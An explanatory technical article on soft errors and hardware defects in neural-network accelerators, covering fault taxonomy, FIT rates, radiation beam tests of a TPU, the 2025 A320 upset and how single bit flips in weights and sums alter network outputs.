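# Hardware faults in safety-critical machine learning: soft errors, deliberate fault injection, reliability requirements and protection of model weights

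## The hardware that runs a neural network and the ways it can fail

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a camera image, into an output, such as the label "truck", by multiplying and adding many numbers. Some of these numbers come from the input, and the others, called weights, come from training and determine what the network computes. Running the trained network on new input is called inference. All but the smallest networks usually do this on an accelerator, a chip or part of a chip designed for this arithmetic. Graphics processors (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and the small neural processing units (NPUs) inside cameras and cars are accelerators.

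An accelerator stores every number as a pattern of bits, and a particle strike, a worn transistor or a deliberate attack can flip one of them. Often this has no effect, but it can also make the program produce a wrong answer without raising an alarm. A soft error is a wrong bit caused by a passing disturbance that doesn't damage the hardware. In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a self-driving car whose network labels a truck as a bird after one soft error. They write that before their work, most researchers believed neural networks tolerated such errors well.

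### From storage to the multiplier

Accelerators differ in detail, but Li and colleagues draw a general design with few parts. A large external memory sits beside the chip. This is usually DRAM, the ordinary main memory of computers, or, in data centres, HBM, which is DRAM stacked in layers for faster access. On the chip, a smaller, faster buffer holds the data needed for the next calculations. The buffer feeds an array of processing elements, each with a multiplier, an adder and a little memory. Control logic, which their drawing omits, controls where and when the data moves.

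The weights in a car's camera system are stored in flash, which keeps its contents without power. When the car starts, a processor copies them into DRAM. *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues, 2024) describes the rest of the route in a small commercial NPU. A controller moves data from external to on-chip memory, a decoder reads the weights there and sends them to the array, and the array multiplies them by the input. Google's much larger chips use the same route, from HBM to on-chip memory to array, according to JAX's *How to Think About TPUs*.

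Inside many arrays the weight then stops moving. Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, describe such a "weight-stationary" design. Each weight sits still in its own cell while the input values, called activations, flow past from left to right. The cell multiplies each passing activation by its weight and adds the product to a running sum, which travels down the column. At the bottom of a column the chip has computed

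y = b + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

where the a's are activations, the w's are the weights in that column and b is one more learned number, the bias. Weights and activations have 8 bits each in this design and the running sum has 32, to leave room for large totals. The chip then scales and rounds the sum back to 8 bits, applies a simple non-linear function and stores the result as an activation for the next layer.

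The first TPU had an array of 256 by 256 multipliers, 24 MiB of on-chip buffer for intermediate results and 8 GiB of external weight memory (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017, *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*). Ironwood, the seventh generation, has four arrays of that size, 128 MiB of on-chip memory and 192 GiB of external memory (HBM) (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*). Google has since announced an eighth generation, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Ironwood's external memory is about 1,500 times as large as its on-chip memory, so nearly all the weights of a large model are in HBM at any moment.

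Control logic took up only 2% of the first TPU's area, compared with 37% for data buffers and 30% for arithmetic, but it matters more than its size suggests. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated permanent defects in a data-centre GPU and found that a defect in control logic often corrupted between 20 and 75% of the output of the processor block containing it. Defects in the arithmetic units usually corrupted far less, though these units fill more of the chip and so collect more defects. A review of 139 papers, cited in *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026), lists control logic among the understudied parts of accelerators.

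### Why a wrong weight stays wrong

Fetching a number from memory takes far more time and energy than multiplying it, so designers reuse each fetched weight as often as they can. ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, has 25.5 million weights and performs 3.9 billion multiply-and-add steps per image, according to *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). It therefore uses each weight about 153 times per image on average, though the number varies greatly between layers. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights across the whole image and may use each one thousands of times, while a fully connected layer uses each weight once per input. At thirty images a second, the average ResNet-50 weight enters some 4,600 multiplications every second, or more than 16 million an hour.

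During inference the chip only reads the weights. On the first TPU, the driver software wrote them into weight memory the first time a model ran, and every later run used the same copy. Nothing in normal operation overwrites a corrupted weight there. Activations are much shorter-lived. *Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out that the chip can discard a layer's input as soon as it has computed the layer's output. How long an error lasts therefore depends on where along the data's path it arose.

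| Place of the wrong bit | How long the error lasts |
|---|---|
| Flash storage | Until someone rewrites the file; a restart does not help |
| DRAM or HBM | Until the system loads the weights afresh from storage |
| On-chip weight buffer or array cell | Until the next block of weights replaces this one |
| Activation or running sum | Normally until the end of the current inference |

In the third row, how long an error lasts depends on whether the network fits on the chip. The first TPU's array held a block of 65,536 weights at a time, so a network with 100 million weights needed at least 1,500 blocks for one pass, and the next block soon replaced a damaged one. A network small enough to fit on the chip can stay there for hours, so an error in the buffer can last as long as one in DRAM. The last row has exceptions too. Recurrent networks carry internal values from one input to the next, and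 language models keep intermediate results for all the text they have processed so far, so a wrong value can persist after the step that produced it.

The distinction between transient and lasting errors is even less clear during training, because training changes the weights. *TrainSDC* (2026) would class a miscalculation as transient if it affects only the current calculation, but such an error can still feed into a weight update. *PHOENIX* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which silent corruption altered the parameters that training produced. Every device that later loads those weights also loads the error, and its memory checks will not detect it.

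### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or presumed cause of an error. If a particle strikes a memory cell in a car's perception system and flips a bit in a weight, the strike is the fault and the flipped bit is the error. A failure occurs only if the system then gives a wrong output, such as classifying a truck as a bird.

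The chain repeats from component to component. When a memory chip delivers a wrong weight, the memory has failed, and for the multiplier that receives the weight, this failure is an external fault. The same event can therefore be a failure to a memory engineer and a fault to a car designer.

Many errors never become failures. Avizienis and colleagues give two reasons. The system may contain redundancy, intended or not, and it may never use the wrong value or may overwrite it. Neural networks have a good deal of unintended redundancy. Overwriting protects the weights in memory much less, for the reason given above. An error that no check has detected is called a latent error, and a wrong weight in DRAM can stay latent for as long as the device is on.

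Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault, such as a voltage dip, passes, while a permanent fault, such as a transistor that always outputs 0, stays. An intermittent fault comes and goes with the conditions. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, from Amazon, describes components that may compute wrongly only at certain temperatures. Repeating the calculation can help distinguish these faults. The repeat usually corrects an error caused by a transient fault in the arithmetic, but a permanent fault will affect the repeat too. An intermittent fault may be absent during the repeat and return later, so it is the hardest to diagnose.

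An error can last longer than the fault that caused it. A particle strike is over in an instant, but a bit that it flips in a stored weight stays flipped. Running the inference again gives the same wrong answer, while reloading the weights corrects the error.

### What can come of a fault

Experimenters who put faults into a chip or a program on purpose, as a test, usually sort the results into four outcomes:

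- No effect. The output is the same as without the fault. Many authors call such a fault masked or benign.
- Silent data corruption (SDC). The output is wrong and no check reports it.
- Detected uncorrectable error (DUE). The hardware detects the error but cannot repair it, and has to stop or restart the work.
- Crash or hang. The program breaks off, or it never finishes.

Definitions of these categories vary slightly. The Open Compute Project, an industry body whose definitions Tung and colleagues follow, adds a category for errors that the hardware detects and repairs, while some authors count crashes and hangs as DUEs. Researchers also choose how long to wait before declaring a hang. Tung and colleagues declared one when a run took more than twice its normal time. In *BitIR*, Dunlavy, Papka and Lan (2026) waited 200 seconds for programs that took under 35 on average. Neither threshold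 would suit a braking system, where an answer half a second late may already be a failure.

Whether a fault counts as silent data corruption or as having no effect depends on the task. Jonckers and colleagues treat a fault as critical only if it changes the winning class, not if it merely shifts the network's output scores. This works for a classifier, but Tyagi and colleagues call it an open question how to define silent data corruption for language models and other generative systems, since two different sentences can both be good answers. A program's own report of whether it ran correctly can also be wrong. Dunlavy and colleagues note that a run may end normally with a wrong result, or report an error although its result is right, so they compared every output with that of a fault-free run, which is not available to a car on the road.

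For this reason, engineers fear silent corruption more than crashes. How common it is remains somewhat disputed. A post on the blog of SIGARCH, the Association for Computing Machinery's computer-architecture group, calls the problem real but warns against exaggerating it.

### Counting failures in FIT

Failures of a single chip are so rare that engineers count them per billion hours. One FIT, short for failures in time, is one failure in a billion hours of operation. Take 10 FIT, a figure that recurs in work on road vehicles:

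10 FIT = 10 failures ÷ 1,000,000,000 hours = 1 failure per 100,000,000 hours

A year has 8,760 hours, so a single device running continuously would fail on average once in about 11,400 years. No chip lasts that long, but the figure is a failure rate for the time the chip is in service. Over fifteen years of continuous running, the chance of at least one such failure is about 0.13%.

A failure rate that seems negligible to the owner of one car can be substantial for the manufacturer. A million devices that run continuously accumulate 8.76 billion hours in a year, and at 10 FIT that means about 88 failures a year, or one every four days. If each device ran for only one hour a day, as a private car might, the fleet would have between three and four failures a year.

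FIT values are also additive. A chip made of two blocks with 4 and 6 FIT has a total of 10 FIT, provided that a failure of either block counts as a failure of the chip. Two FIT rates are directly comparable only if they count the same outcomes. Tyagi and colleagues include crashes as well as silent corruption, so their FIT rates cannot be compared directly with rates of silent corruption alone.

### When stopping is safe and when it is not

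Avizienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A use is safety-critical when a failure could have such consequences, even if the chip is inexpensive and the network is simple. Such uses include detecting breast cancer in medical images and monitoring drivers' attention, for which the chip maker NXP combines Arm's small NPUs with its own processors. Air traffic control has also used speech recognition to improve communications, which is partly why Tyagi and colleagues included a speech network in their tests.

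In all these cases a person can take over if the system stops. The driver monitor can switch itself off and light a warning lamp, a radiologist can read the scan unaided, and the controller still has the radio. Such systems can be fail-safe, which means that their failures are, to an acceptable extent, only minor ones. One way to achieve this is to ensure that the system can fail only by halting. Avizienis and colleagues call this fail-stop, or fail-silent if the halted system delivers no output. A detected error in such a system is only a nuisance, so safety depends mainly on good error detection.

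A self-driving car at motorway speed cannot safely shut down when a fault occurs. If its perception chip halts, the car still has to steer, at least until it reaches the hard shoulder. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* gives delay and security as the reasons why vehicles process their data on board, so a distant data centre could hardly take over. The car must be fail-operational, meaning that after a fault it must keep delivering the essential service, perhaps in a degraded mode with lower speed and fewer functions. Even a detected error is dangerous unless something else, normally a second set of hardware, can take over within a fraction of a second.

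The distinction also changes the consequences of a false alarm. A check that stops the driver monitor too often irritates the driver. In a driverless car, the same check makes a healthy vehicle pull over, with some risk each time, but loosening it will let more real errors through. Avizienis and colleagues list availability and safety among the attributes that can conflict, and they do conflict when a designer sets such a threshold.

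## How radiation and defects flip bits by accident

How often accidental bit flips occur in a car or a data centre depends on their cause. Some causes come from outside the circuit, mainly particles from space and from the chip's own packaging. Others arise inside it, such as a badly made transistor or a sagging supply voltage.

### From a particle to a flipped bit

Cosmic rays are fast particles, mostly protons, from the Sun and from far beyond it. High in the atmosphere they hit the nuclei of air atoms, and the fragments hit other nuclei. Muons, heavier relatives of the electron, are about a hundred times as common at sea level as any other particle, according to a lecture from the US Particle Accelerator School, but they very rarely interact with silicon. Fast neutrons are the dominant source of soft errors, according to Patel's *Accelerated Neutron SER Testing and Calculation of Terrestrial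 Failure Rates*, a technical note from the memory maker Cypress.

A neutron has no electric charge, so it usually passes through a chip without effect. Occasionally it hits the nucleus of a silicon atom and breaks it up or knocks it out of place. The resulting charged particles knock electrons loose from atoms along their path. An alpha particle, which consists of two protons and two neutrons, is already charged and knocks electrons loose directly. Traces of uranium and thorium in the solder and packaging emit alpha particles, so chips are exposed to them at any altitude.

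Freeing one electron in silicon takes about 3.6 electronvolts (eV), a unit of energy used for single particles. A fragment that loses one million electronvolts (1 MeV) in the silicon therefore frees about 280,000 electrons, with a total charge of about 44 femtocoulombs (fC). A femtocoulomb is a millionth of a billionth of a coulomb.

On-chip memory is usually SRAM. Each SRAM cell has two halves wired in a loop, so that each half holds the other in its state. A particle flips the cell in four steps:

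1. The particle or a fragment leaves a track of free electrons near a transistor that is switched off.
2. The electric field at the edge of that transistor pulls the charge in, and a brief current flows where there should be none.
3. Another transistor in the same half supplies current to restore the voltage, but it can deliver only a limited amount.
4. If the voltage moves far enough before it recovers, the other half of the cell switches over. The two halves now hold each other in the wrong state, and the bit stays flipped.

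A cell's critical charge is the smallest collected charge that flips it. *NESSA* (2026), which describes a neutron source at Uppsala University, marks 1 fC, or about 6,200 electrons, as a reference value in its simulation of neutron strikes on silicon. A fragment that lost 1 MeV would free more than forty times as much charge, although a cell collects only the part released close to it.

One particle can also flip several neighbouring cells, from two to several hundred according to Patel. Whether the errors can be corrected depends less on the number of flipped bits than on which words of memory contain them, because the common error-correcting code SECDED can repair one wrong bit in a word but not two. A particle can also cause a latchup by switching on an unintended current path through the chip. The device then works again only after someone turns the power off and on, and the current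 may damage it permanently.

A multiplier consists largely of logic gates, which store no bits that a particle could flip. Tyagi and colleagues explain that a strike on a gate instead produces a short voltage pulse. The pulse travels through the gates until it reaches a flip-flop, a one-bit store that records its input at each tick of the clock. If the pulse is present at the tick, the flip-flop records the wrong value, and from then on the error is the same as if a particle had hit the flip-flop itself. Most pulses are never recorded, because they can fade on the way, arrive between two ticks, or reach a gate whose other input already decides the result.

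### Smaller transistors and larger chips

A smaller transistor is less likely to be hit by a particle and collects less charge from a track that passes nearby, but it also needs less charge to flip. Between the 16 nm and 7 nm generations of manufacturing technology, the drop in collected charge mattered more. Tyagi and colleagues estimate that silent corruption in the blocks of Arm's Ethos-U55 would be 3.3 times as frequent at 16 nm as at 7 nm. They combined their simulations with published error rates for single flip-flops and did not test two versions of the chip.

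A lower error rate per cell does not guarantee a lower error rate per chip, because designers use the saved space for more cells. If each flip-flop becomes 3.3 times as robust but the chip has 3.3 times as many of them, it has as many errors as before. On-chip memory grew about fivefold from Google's first TPU to Ironwood, which alone would more than cancel a 3.3-fold improvement per cell.

Pulses in logic have also become more important. A faster clock gives flip-flops more chances to catch a pulse, and gates running at a lower voltage are easier to disturb. Tyagi and colleagues write that most earlier studies ignored these pulses, but that the pulses' contribution is no longer negligible. When they included pulses in their analysis, every block of the Ethos-U55 came out less reliable. A protection scheme designed for an older manufacturing process may therefore protect the wrong blocks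 in a newer one.

The improvement per transistor may have ended. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) write that sensitivity to single particles has historically fallen, but that this trend does not continue beyond the 5 nm generation.

### Measuring the rate in a particle beam

At ground level, a single chip might run for centuries before a neutron corrupted a result, so engineers test chips in an intense neutron beam. *Evaluation of Xilinx Deep Learning Processing Unit under Neutron Irradiation* (2022) describes the ChipIr facility in England, where 800 MeV protons strike a block of tungsten and knock out neutrons with energies similar to those in the atmosphere. In the tests for *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (2022), about 3.5 million neutrons crossed each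 square centimetre every second. The natural rate at sea level is about 13 per square centimetre every hour, so an hour in this beam corresponds to roughly 110,000 years on the ground.

The experimenters count errors and divide by the number of particles that crossed each square centimetre:

cross-section = number of errors ÷ particles per cm²

The result is an area. *Experimental evaluation of neutron-induced errors on a multicore RISC-V platform* (2022) explains it as the area of the circuit that produces an error if a particle hits it. Multiplying this area by the natural flux, the number of particles per square centimetre per hour, gives errors per hour, and a further factor of a billion converts them to FIT:

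FIT = cross-section × flux × 1,000,000,000

Beam testing works only if the beam does not create situations that would rarely occur naturally, such as two strikes during the same inference. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* therefore kept the error rate below one per 1,000 runs.

Even careful tests leave considerable uncertainty. Patel reports that beams with a broad range of energies gave failure rates about 45 to 70% higher than beams of nearly uniform energy. *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) describes irradiating an Nvidia GPU for more than fifteen hours, but the error bars were still wide because only one GPU was tested. Error rates also depend on temperature. They rose steadily as Cypress's 90 nm memories got warmer, and less steeply in its 65 nm memories.

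### Google's proton test of a TPU

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google have published the first radiation test of a high-performance AI accelerator. They propose putting TPUs on satellites, where sunlight is nearly constant but radiation is much stronger than on the ground, so they tested whether a standard chip would survive there. The test covered Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU, and its AMD host server.

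A cyclotron at the University of California, Davis, supplied a beam of 67 MeV protons wide enough to cover both the processor and its HBM stacks. The main heatsink blocked the top of the chip, so the beam came from below, through the aluminium chassis, a smaller heatsink and the circuit board. Most of the protons got through but lost energy on the way, and some set off nuclear reactions in the metal. A mixture of secondary particles and protons with energies below 67 MeV therefore reached the silicon.

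The team expected hardware on a satellite in its planned orbit, behind shielding equivalent to 10 mm of aluminium, to receive about 150 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year, or 750 rad over five years. Permanent damage was not the main problem. Stress tests of the HBM became irregular after 2,000 rad, almost three times the five-year dose, and everything else still worked at 15,000 rad, the highest dose tested.

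Transient errors were much more frequent. The team ran three kinds of software in the beam: memory tests, arithmetic tests that made little use of the HBM, and a complete transformer, the type of network behind language models. The last column of the table is 150 rad divided by the dose per event.

| Event | Dose per event | Cross-section per chip | Expected events a year in orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
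| Silent data corruption | 14.4 to 20 rad | 6 to 9 × 10⁻⁹ cm² | 7.5 to 10 |
| Uncorrectable HBM error | about 44 rad | about 3 × 10⁻⁹ cm² | 3.4 |
| Crash of the TPU system | about 5,000 rad | about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ cm² | 0.03 |
| Crash from the host's memory | 400 rad | not given | 0.4 |
| Crash from the host's processor | 450 rad | not given | 0.3 |

A cross-section of 9 × 10⁻⁹ cm² is less than one square micrometre, a tiny fraction of the chip. Nearly all protons pass through without hitting a nucleus, and many of the errors that arise never reach the output.

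The silent corruption came mostly from the core logic and the on-chip SRAM. The team inferred this from runs that produced wrong data although the HBM had reported no uncorrectable error. The HBM has ECC, and its errors showed up as detected uncorrectable errors, which stopped the test. The team averaged the HBM figure over 203 such events. They could not determine how many errors the ECC had corrected, because the memory's firmware reports corrected errors only above a threshold that the vendor sets.

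Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put the risk in orbit at about one corrupted inference in 3 million. The figure follows from an average of one silent corruption per 17 rad:

150 rad a year ÷ 17 rad = 8.8 corruptions a year

31.5 million seconds a year ÷ 8.8 = about 3.6 million seconds per corruption

They assumed one inference per second, so the number of inferences equals the number of seconds. A chip that ran ten shorter inferences a second would corrupt about one in 36 million but still have about nine corruptions a year. The calculation also counts one spoiled inference per corruption, though a flipped weight in on-chip memory could spoil several in a row. The transformer test could not measure how often this happens because it stopped at the first significant error.

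The team considers the rate probably acceptable for inference. They leave training open, since an unnoticed error there can end up in the weights.

### A rough estimate for the ground

The same cross-section gives a rough idea of Trillium's error rate on the ground. This is an extrapolation from published figures, not a measurement. JESD89, the test standard of the chip industry's standards body JEDEC, uses sea level in New York City as its reference point, according to Patel. The beam studies above take the neutron flux there as 13 per square centimetre per hour, while Patel uses 12. With 13, the lower and upper ends of the measured range give

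6 × 10⁻⁹ × 13 × 1,000,000,000 = 78 FIT

9 × 10⁻⁹ × 13 × 1,000,000,000 = 117 FIT

or roughly 80 to 120 FIT per chip for silent corruption. In orbit, 8.8 corruptions a year correspond to about a million FIT, some 10,000 times as much.

The estimate treats a proton in Google's beam as equivalent to a neutron in the atmosphere. This is partly justified because, above about 20 MeV, both particles upset chips mainly by hitting nuclei, and at similar rates. JEDEC's *JESD89-3B* therefore allows tests of ground-level error rates in either a neutron or a proton beam. However, the protons that reached the TPU had lost energy, and a slow proton can free enough electrons to flip a very small cell without hitting a nucleus. If many did so, the true ground rate is lower than the estimate.

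Other simplifications make the estimate too low. It leaves out alpha particles from the packaging, as well as neutrons below 10 MeV, which JESD89 has not counted. *The Effect of 1–10-MeV Neutrons on the JESD89 Test Standard* discusses lowering this limit to 1 MeV, since chips may be sensitive to neutrons below 10 MeV. Even thermal neutrons, which have slowed to the speed of the surrounding atoms, can upset some chips. Cecchetto, García Alía and colleagues (2020), in *Thermal Neutron-Induced SEUs in the LHC Accelerator Environment*, call them a major concern for the electronics around the Large Hadron Collider. Together, these uncertainties could easily change the result by a factor of two or three in either direction.

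At 100 FIT, a single chip would have one silent corruption about every 1,140 years, but a cluster of 10,000 chips would have one every six weeks. Older hardware may have been much worse. *Calculation of the High-Energy Neutron Flux for Anticipating Errors and Recovery Techniques* (2022) models Titan, a supercomputer from 2012, and estimates about 2,300 FIT per processor for silent corruption on a day when air pressure is slightly low and less air shields the machine. With thousands of processors, Titan would have about one silent error a day at that rate.

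### The Airbus A320 in 2025

Neutrons are a few hundred times as common at cruising altitude as at sea level, so aircraft makers have dealt for decades with the bit flips they cause. The best-known recent case didn't involve machine learning, but it shows how hard it can be to establish that a particle caused a failure.

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet, in smooth air and with the autopilot on, when its nose dropped. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that reproduces the records of the US National Transportation Safety Board. Four flight attendants and eighteen passengers had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. The event lasted four to five seconds and probably occurred during a switchover between two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), according to the French investigation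 agency's notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. These computers move the control surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. JetBlue identified one of the ELACs as the cause and replaced it, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*.

On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation" might corrupt data critical to the flight controls, and told airlines to act at once. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected. The fix was to return the affected computers from a standard called L104 to the previous one, L103+. Three days later, Airbus (2025) reported that airlines had fewer than 100 aircraft left to modify.

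Specialists soon questioned the Sun's role in the incident on 30 October. In the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025), Keith Ryden and Clive Dyer call the wording puzzling, because radiation that day was normal for the altitude. A solar storm on 11 November briefly raised radiation at cruising altitude to almost ten times normal. *Single Event Upset*, from SIDC, Belgium's centre for solar research, also finds no burst of solar particles on 30 October and considers an ordinary cosmic ray the most plausible cause. According to SIDC, Airbus tested many scenarios on a simulator with real aircraft components and ruled out all except a radiation upset. If so, Airbus inferred a particle strike by eliminating other causes, and no one has published direct evidence of a flipped bit.

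The official documents are even more cautious. The NTSB's narrative calls the ELAC software's design a "possible contributing factor" and says the investigation is ongoing. In July 2026 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency replaced its emergency order with a permanent one. The new order, *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), again lists an ELAC malfunction as a possible contributing factor and does not mention radiation. It warns that in the worst case the elevator could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

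The remedy was to return to an older software version, although the software a computer runs does not affect how often particles strike it. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, offers an explanation and labels it a guess. Aircraft normally survive upsets because several computers calculate the same thing and outvote the one that is wrong, and because software keeps spare copies of important values. Daniels, who worked on the landing-gear software of the Airbus A380, recalls that it stored every critical value three times. The L104 standard may have added a function that the other computers did not check and whose data had no spare copies. If so, the rate of bit flips stayed the same, but one flip went uncorrected in the new software.

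Bit flips are common at altitude. SIDC cites an estimate of about 60 errors per hour in each gigabyte of memory at the peak of the November storm. Euronews' *Space storms could put airline passengers at radiation risk, scientists warn* (2026) reports that bit flips could rise from a few per hour to thousands in extreme storms. Since aircraft fly every day without incident, nearly all of these flips must be either harmless or caught by checks.

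An earlier case is a reason not to blame cosmic rays too quickly. In 2008 a Qantas A330 pitched down over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 passengers. Ryden and Dyer call the two events uncannily similar, but SIDC points out that the Australian investigators judged an upset by a particle extremely unlikely in the Qantas case. They attributed the pitch-down to a faulty sensor unit and a limitation in the flight-control software.

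### Defects, ageing and voltage droop

Chips also produce errors without outside interference. At every tick of the clock, the flip-flops record whatever signals have arrived. If a transistor switches too slowly and its signal is late, they record the old value or a wrong one. Manufacturing defects, ageing and dips in the supply voltage can cause these delays.

A factory rejects chips with gross defects, such as a broken wire. A slightly thin wire or slightly weak transistor is more troublesome because the circuit may still pass every factory test. It then fails only when a certain calculation uses the defective part while the chip is hot or the voltage is low. A multiplier with such a defect can give correct results for all but a few pairs of numbers.

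Ageing produces similar faults in chips that were once sound. Over years of use, charge becomes trapped in the transistors' insulating layer, which makes the transistors switch more slowly. Current also gradually moves metal atoms along the wires, which can thin a wire until it breaks. Manufacturers leave a safety margin in the clock speed for these effects, but a circuit path that started with little margin can use it up early.

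Voltage droop is a brief dip in the supply voltage. When thousands of multipliers start at the same moment, they draw a surge of current, and the voltage drops until the power supply compensates. All the transistors in that region slow down for a few billionths of a second. Tyagi and colleagues count droop among the causes of soft errors, but it depends on what the chip is doing. If a program causes the same surge many times a second, the same weak path has many chances to fail.

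Defects and ageing damage stay in the chip, so the same circuit can repeat a mistake whenever it processes the same numbers under the same conditions. After a particle strike, the next particle will almost certainly hit a different cell in a different chip. At 100 FIT, the chance of even one soft error in a given chip in a month is less than one in 10,000, so an engineer who sees two unexplained errors from one chip in a month has good reason to suspect a defect.

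### What large fleets have found

Engineers long attributed silent errors mainly to radiation. This changed in 2021, when two operators of very large data centres described general-purpose processors (CPUs) that repeatedly made calculation errors. Neither operator was writing about accelerators.

Hochschild, Turner and colleagues at Google reported a few faulty cores per several thousand machines in *Cores that don't count* (2021). A core is one of the independent calculating units in a processor, and usually only one core on a chip was faulty. The faulty cores failed intermittently and often got worse with time, and their error rate depended on temperature, voltage and clock speed. One core made encryption errors that cancelled out when the same core decrypted the data, so a test run only on that core would have found nothing wrong. Decrypting the data on any other machine produced gibberish.

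In *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021), Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues at Meta traced lost files to a single processor core. The core computed the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156, although it correctly computed 142 for 1.1 to the power of 52. A program used this kind of calculation to find a file's size before unpacking it. When the result was wrongly 0, the program treated the file as empty and did not unpack it, so the file went missing without an alarm. Meta found hundreds of processors with silent errors among hundreds of thousands of machines.

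The most precise figure comes from the Chinese cloud company Alibaba, where Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested more than a million processors and found that 3.61 in every 10,000 produced silent corruption (*Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, 2023). As a rough comparison, ten thousand chips at 100 FIT would together have about nine silent soft errors a year, scattered at random. Ten thousand processors with Alibaba's defect rate would include three or four bad ones, and if just one of them made a mistake every hour, it would produce 8,760 errors in a year, all affecting the users of that one processor.

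Most published figures for accelerators come from training large language models, where thousands of chips work on one task for weeks. In its first report on its Gemini models (2023), Google said it expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 Nvidia GPUs, and attributes six of them to silent data corruption. At 100 FIT per chip, radiation alone would have caused about two silent errors in that time. Meta's GPUs differ from Google's TPUs, and Meta could count only the corruption it noticed, so the comparison cannot show how many of the six came from particles and how many from defects.

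A data centre can take a suspect chip out of service, test it for hours and replace it. A car keeps the same chip for its whole life, and no one compares that chip's results with those of thousands of other chips. If ageing makes one of the chip's multipliers unreliable after eight years, checks inside the car have to find the fault.

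## How one wrong bit changes a network's output

Most flipped bits don't change a network's final result. Some errors disappear within a few steps of arithmetic, and others reach the last layer but don't change which label ranks first. Only a small minority of flips change the result, and most of those occur in a few bit positions because of how chips represent numbers.

### What a flip does to the number 0.5

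Floating-point formats work like scientific notation in base two. One bit gives the sign, several bits give the exponent, and the rest give the fraction, which holds the digits. FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits. BF16, a format common in neural networks, also has 16 bits in all but uses 8 for the exponent and only 7 for the fraction, so it covers a much wider range with less precision. In both formats an ordinary number has the value

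value = ± 1.fraction × 2^(E − offset)

where E is the exponent field read as a whole number. The offset is 15 in FP16 and 127 in BF16.

The number 0.5 is 2⁻¹, so FP16 stores E as 14, or 01110 in binary. If the top exponent bit flips, E becomes 30, or 11110, and the number becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. In BF16 the same flip raises E from 126 to 254, and the number becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

INT8 has no exponent. It stores a whole number from −128 to 127, which the chip multiplies by a fixed step. With a step of 1/128, 0.5 is stored as 64. Flipping the top bit, which counts as −128, causes the largest error and changes 64 to −64, so 0.5 becomes −0.5.

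| Format | Flipped bit | 0.5 becomes | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | Top exponent bit | 32,768 | 32,767.5 |
| FP16 | Sign bit | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| FP16 | Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| FP16 | Lowest fraction bit | about 0.5005 | under 0.0005 |
| INT8 | Top bit | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| INT8 | Lowest bit | about 0.508 | about 0.008 |

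An exponent flip does this much damage only when it turns a 0 into a 1. A flip from 1 to 0 makes the number smaller, so 0.5 can lose at most 0.5. But the top exponent bit of a weight is nearly always 0. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2025) examined a network that assigns a class to every pixel of a driving scene. More than 99.9% of its parameters were smaller than 2 in size, so a flip of the top exponent bit could only enlarge them. For a value between 1 and 2, this flip produces infinity or NaN ("not a number"), which usually turns every later result into NaN as well.

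If a weight of 0.5 multiplies an activation of 0.1, it adds 0.05 to the running sum. Flipping the weight's lowest FP16 bit changes that contribution by less than 0.00005, while flipping its top exponent bit raises the contribution to about 3,277, which outweighs everything else in the sum.

INT8 limits the damage from a bit flip only in values that the chip holds in 8 bits. The running sum of products usually has 32 bits, and flipping its second-highest bit changes it by more than a billion.

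### How errors die out

Rounding usually removes small errors, because many neighbouring 32-bit sums give the same result when the chip scales them back to 8 bits. In *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic*, Napolean, Srivastava and Periathambi (2026) flipped single bits in the 32-bit sums of a medical language model that used INT8. Flips in the lowest 24 bits had no effect on the output.

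The activation function, the simple non-linear step after each sum, removes some errors. The most common one in image networks, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. If an error turns a sum of −2 into −5,000, ReLU still outputs zero, but if the error turns it into +5,000, ReLU passes the 5,000 on.

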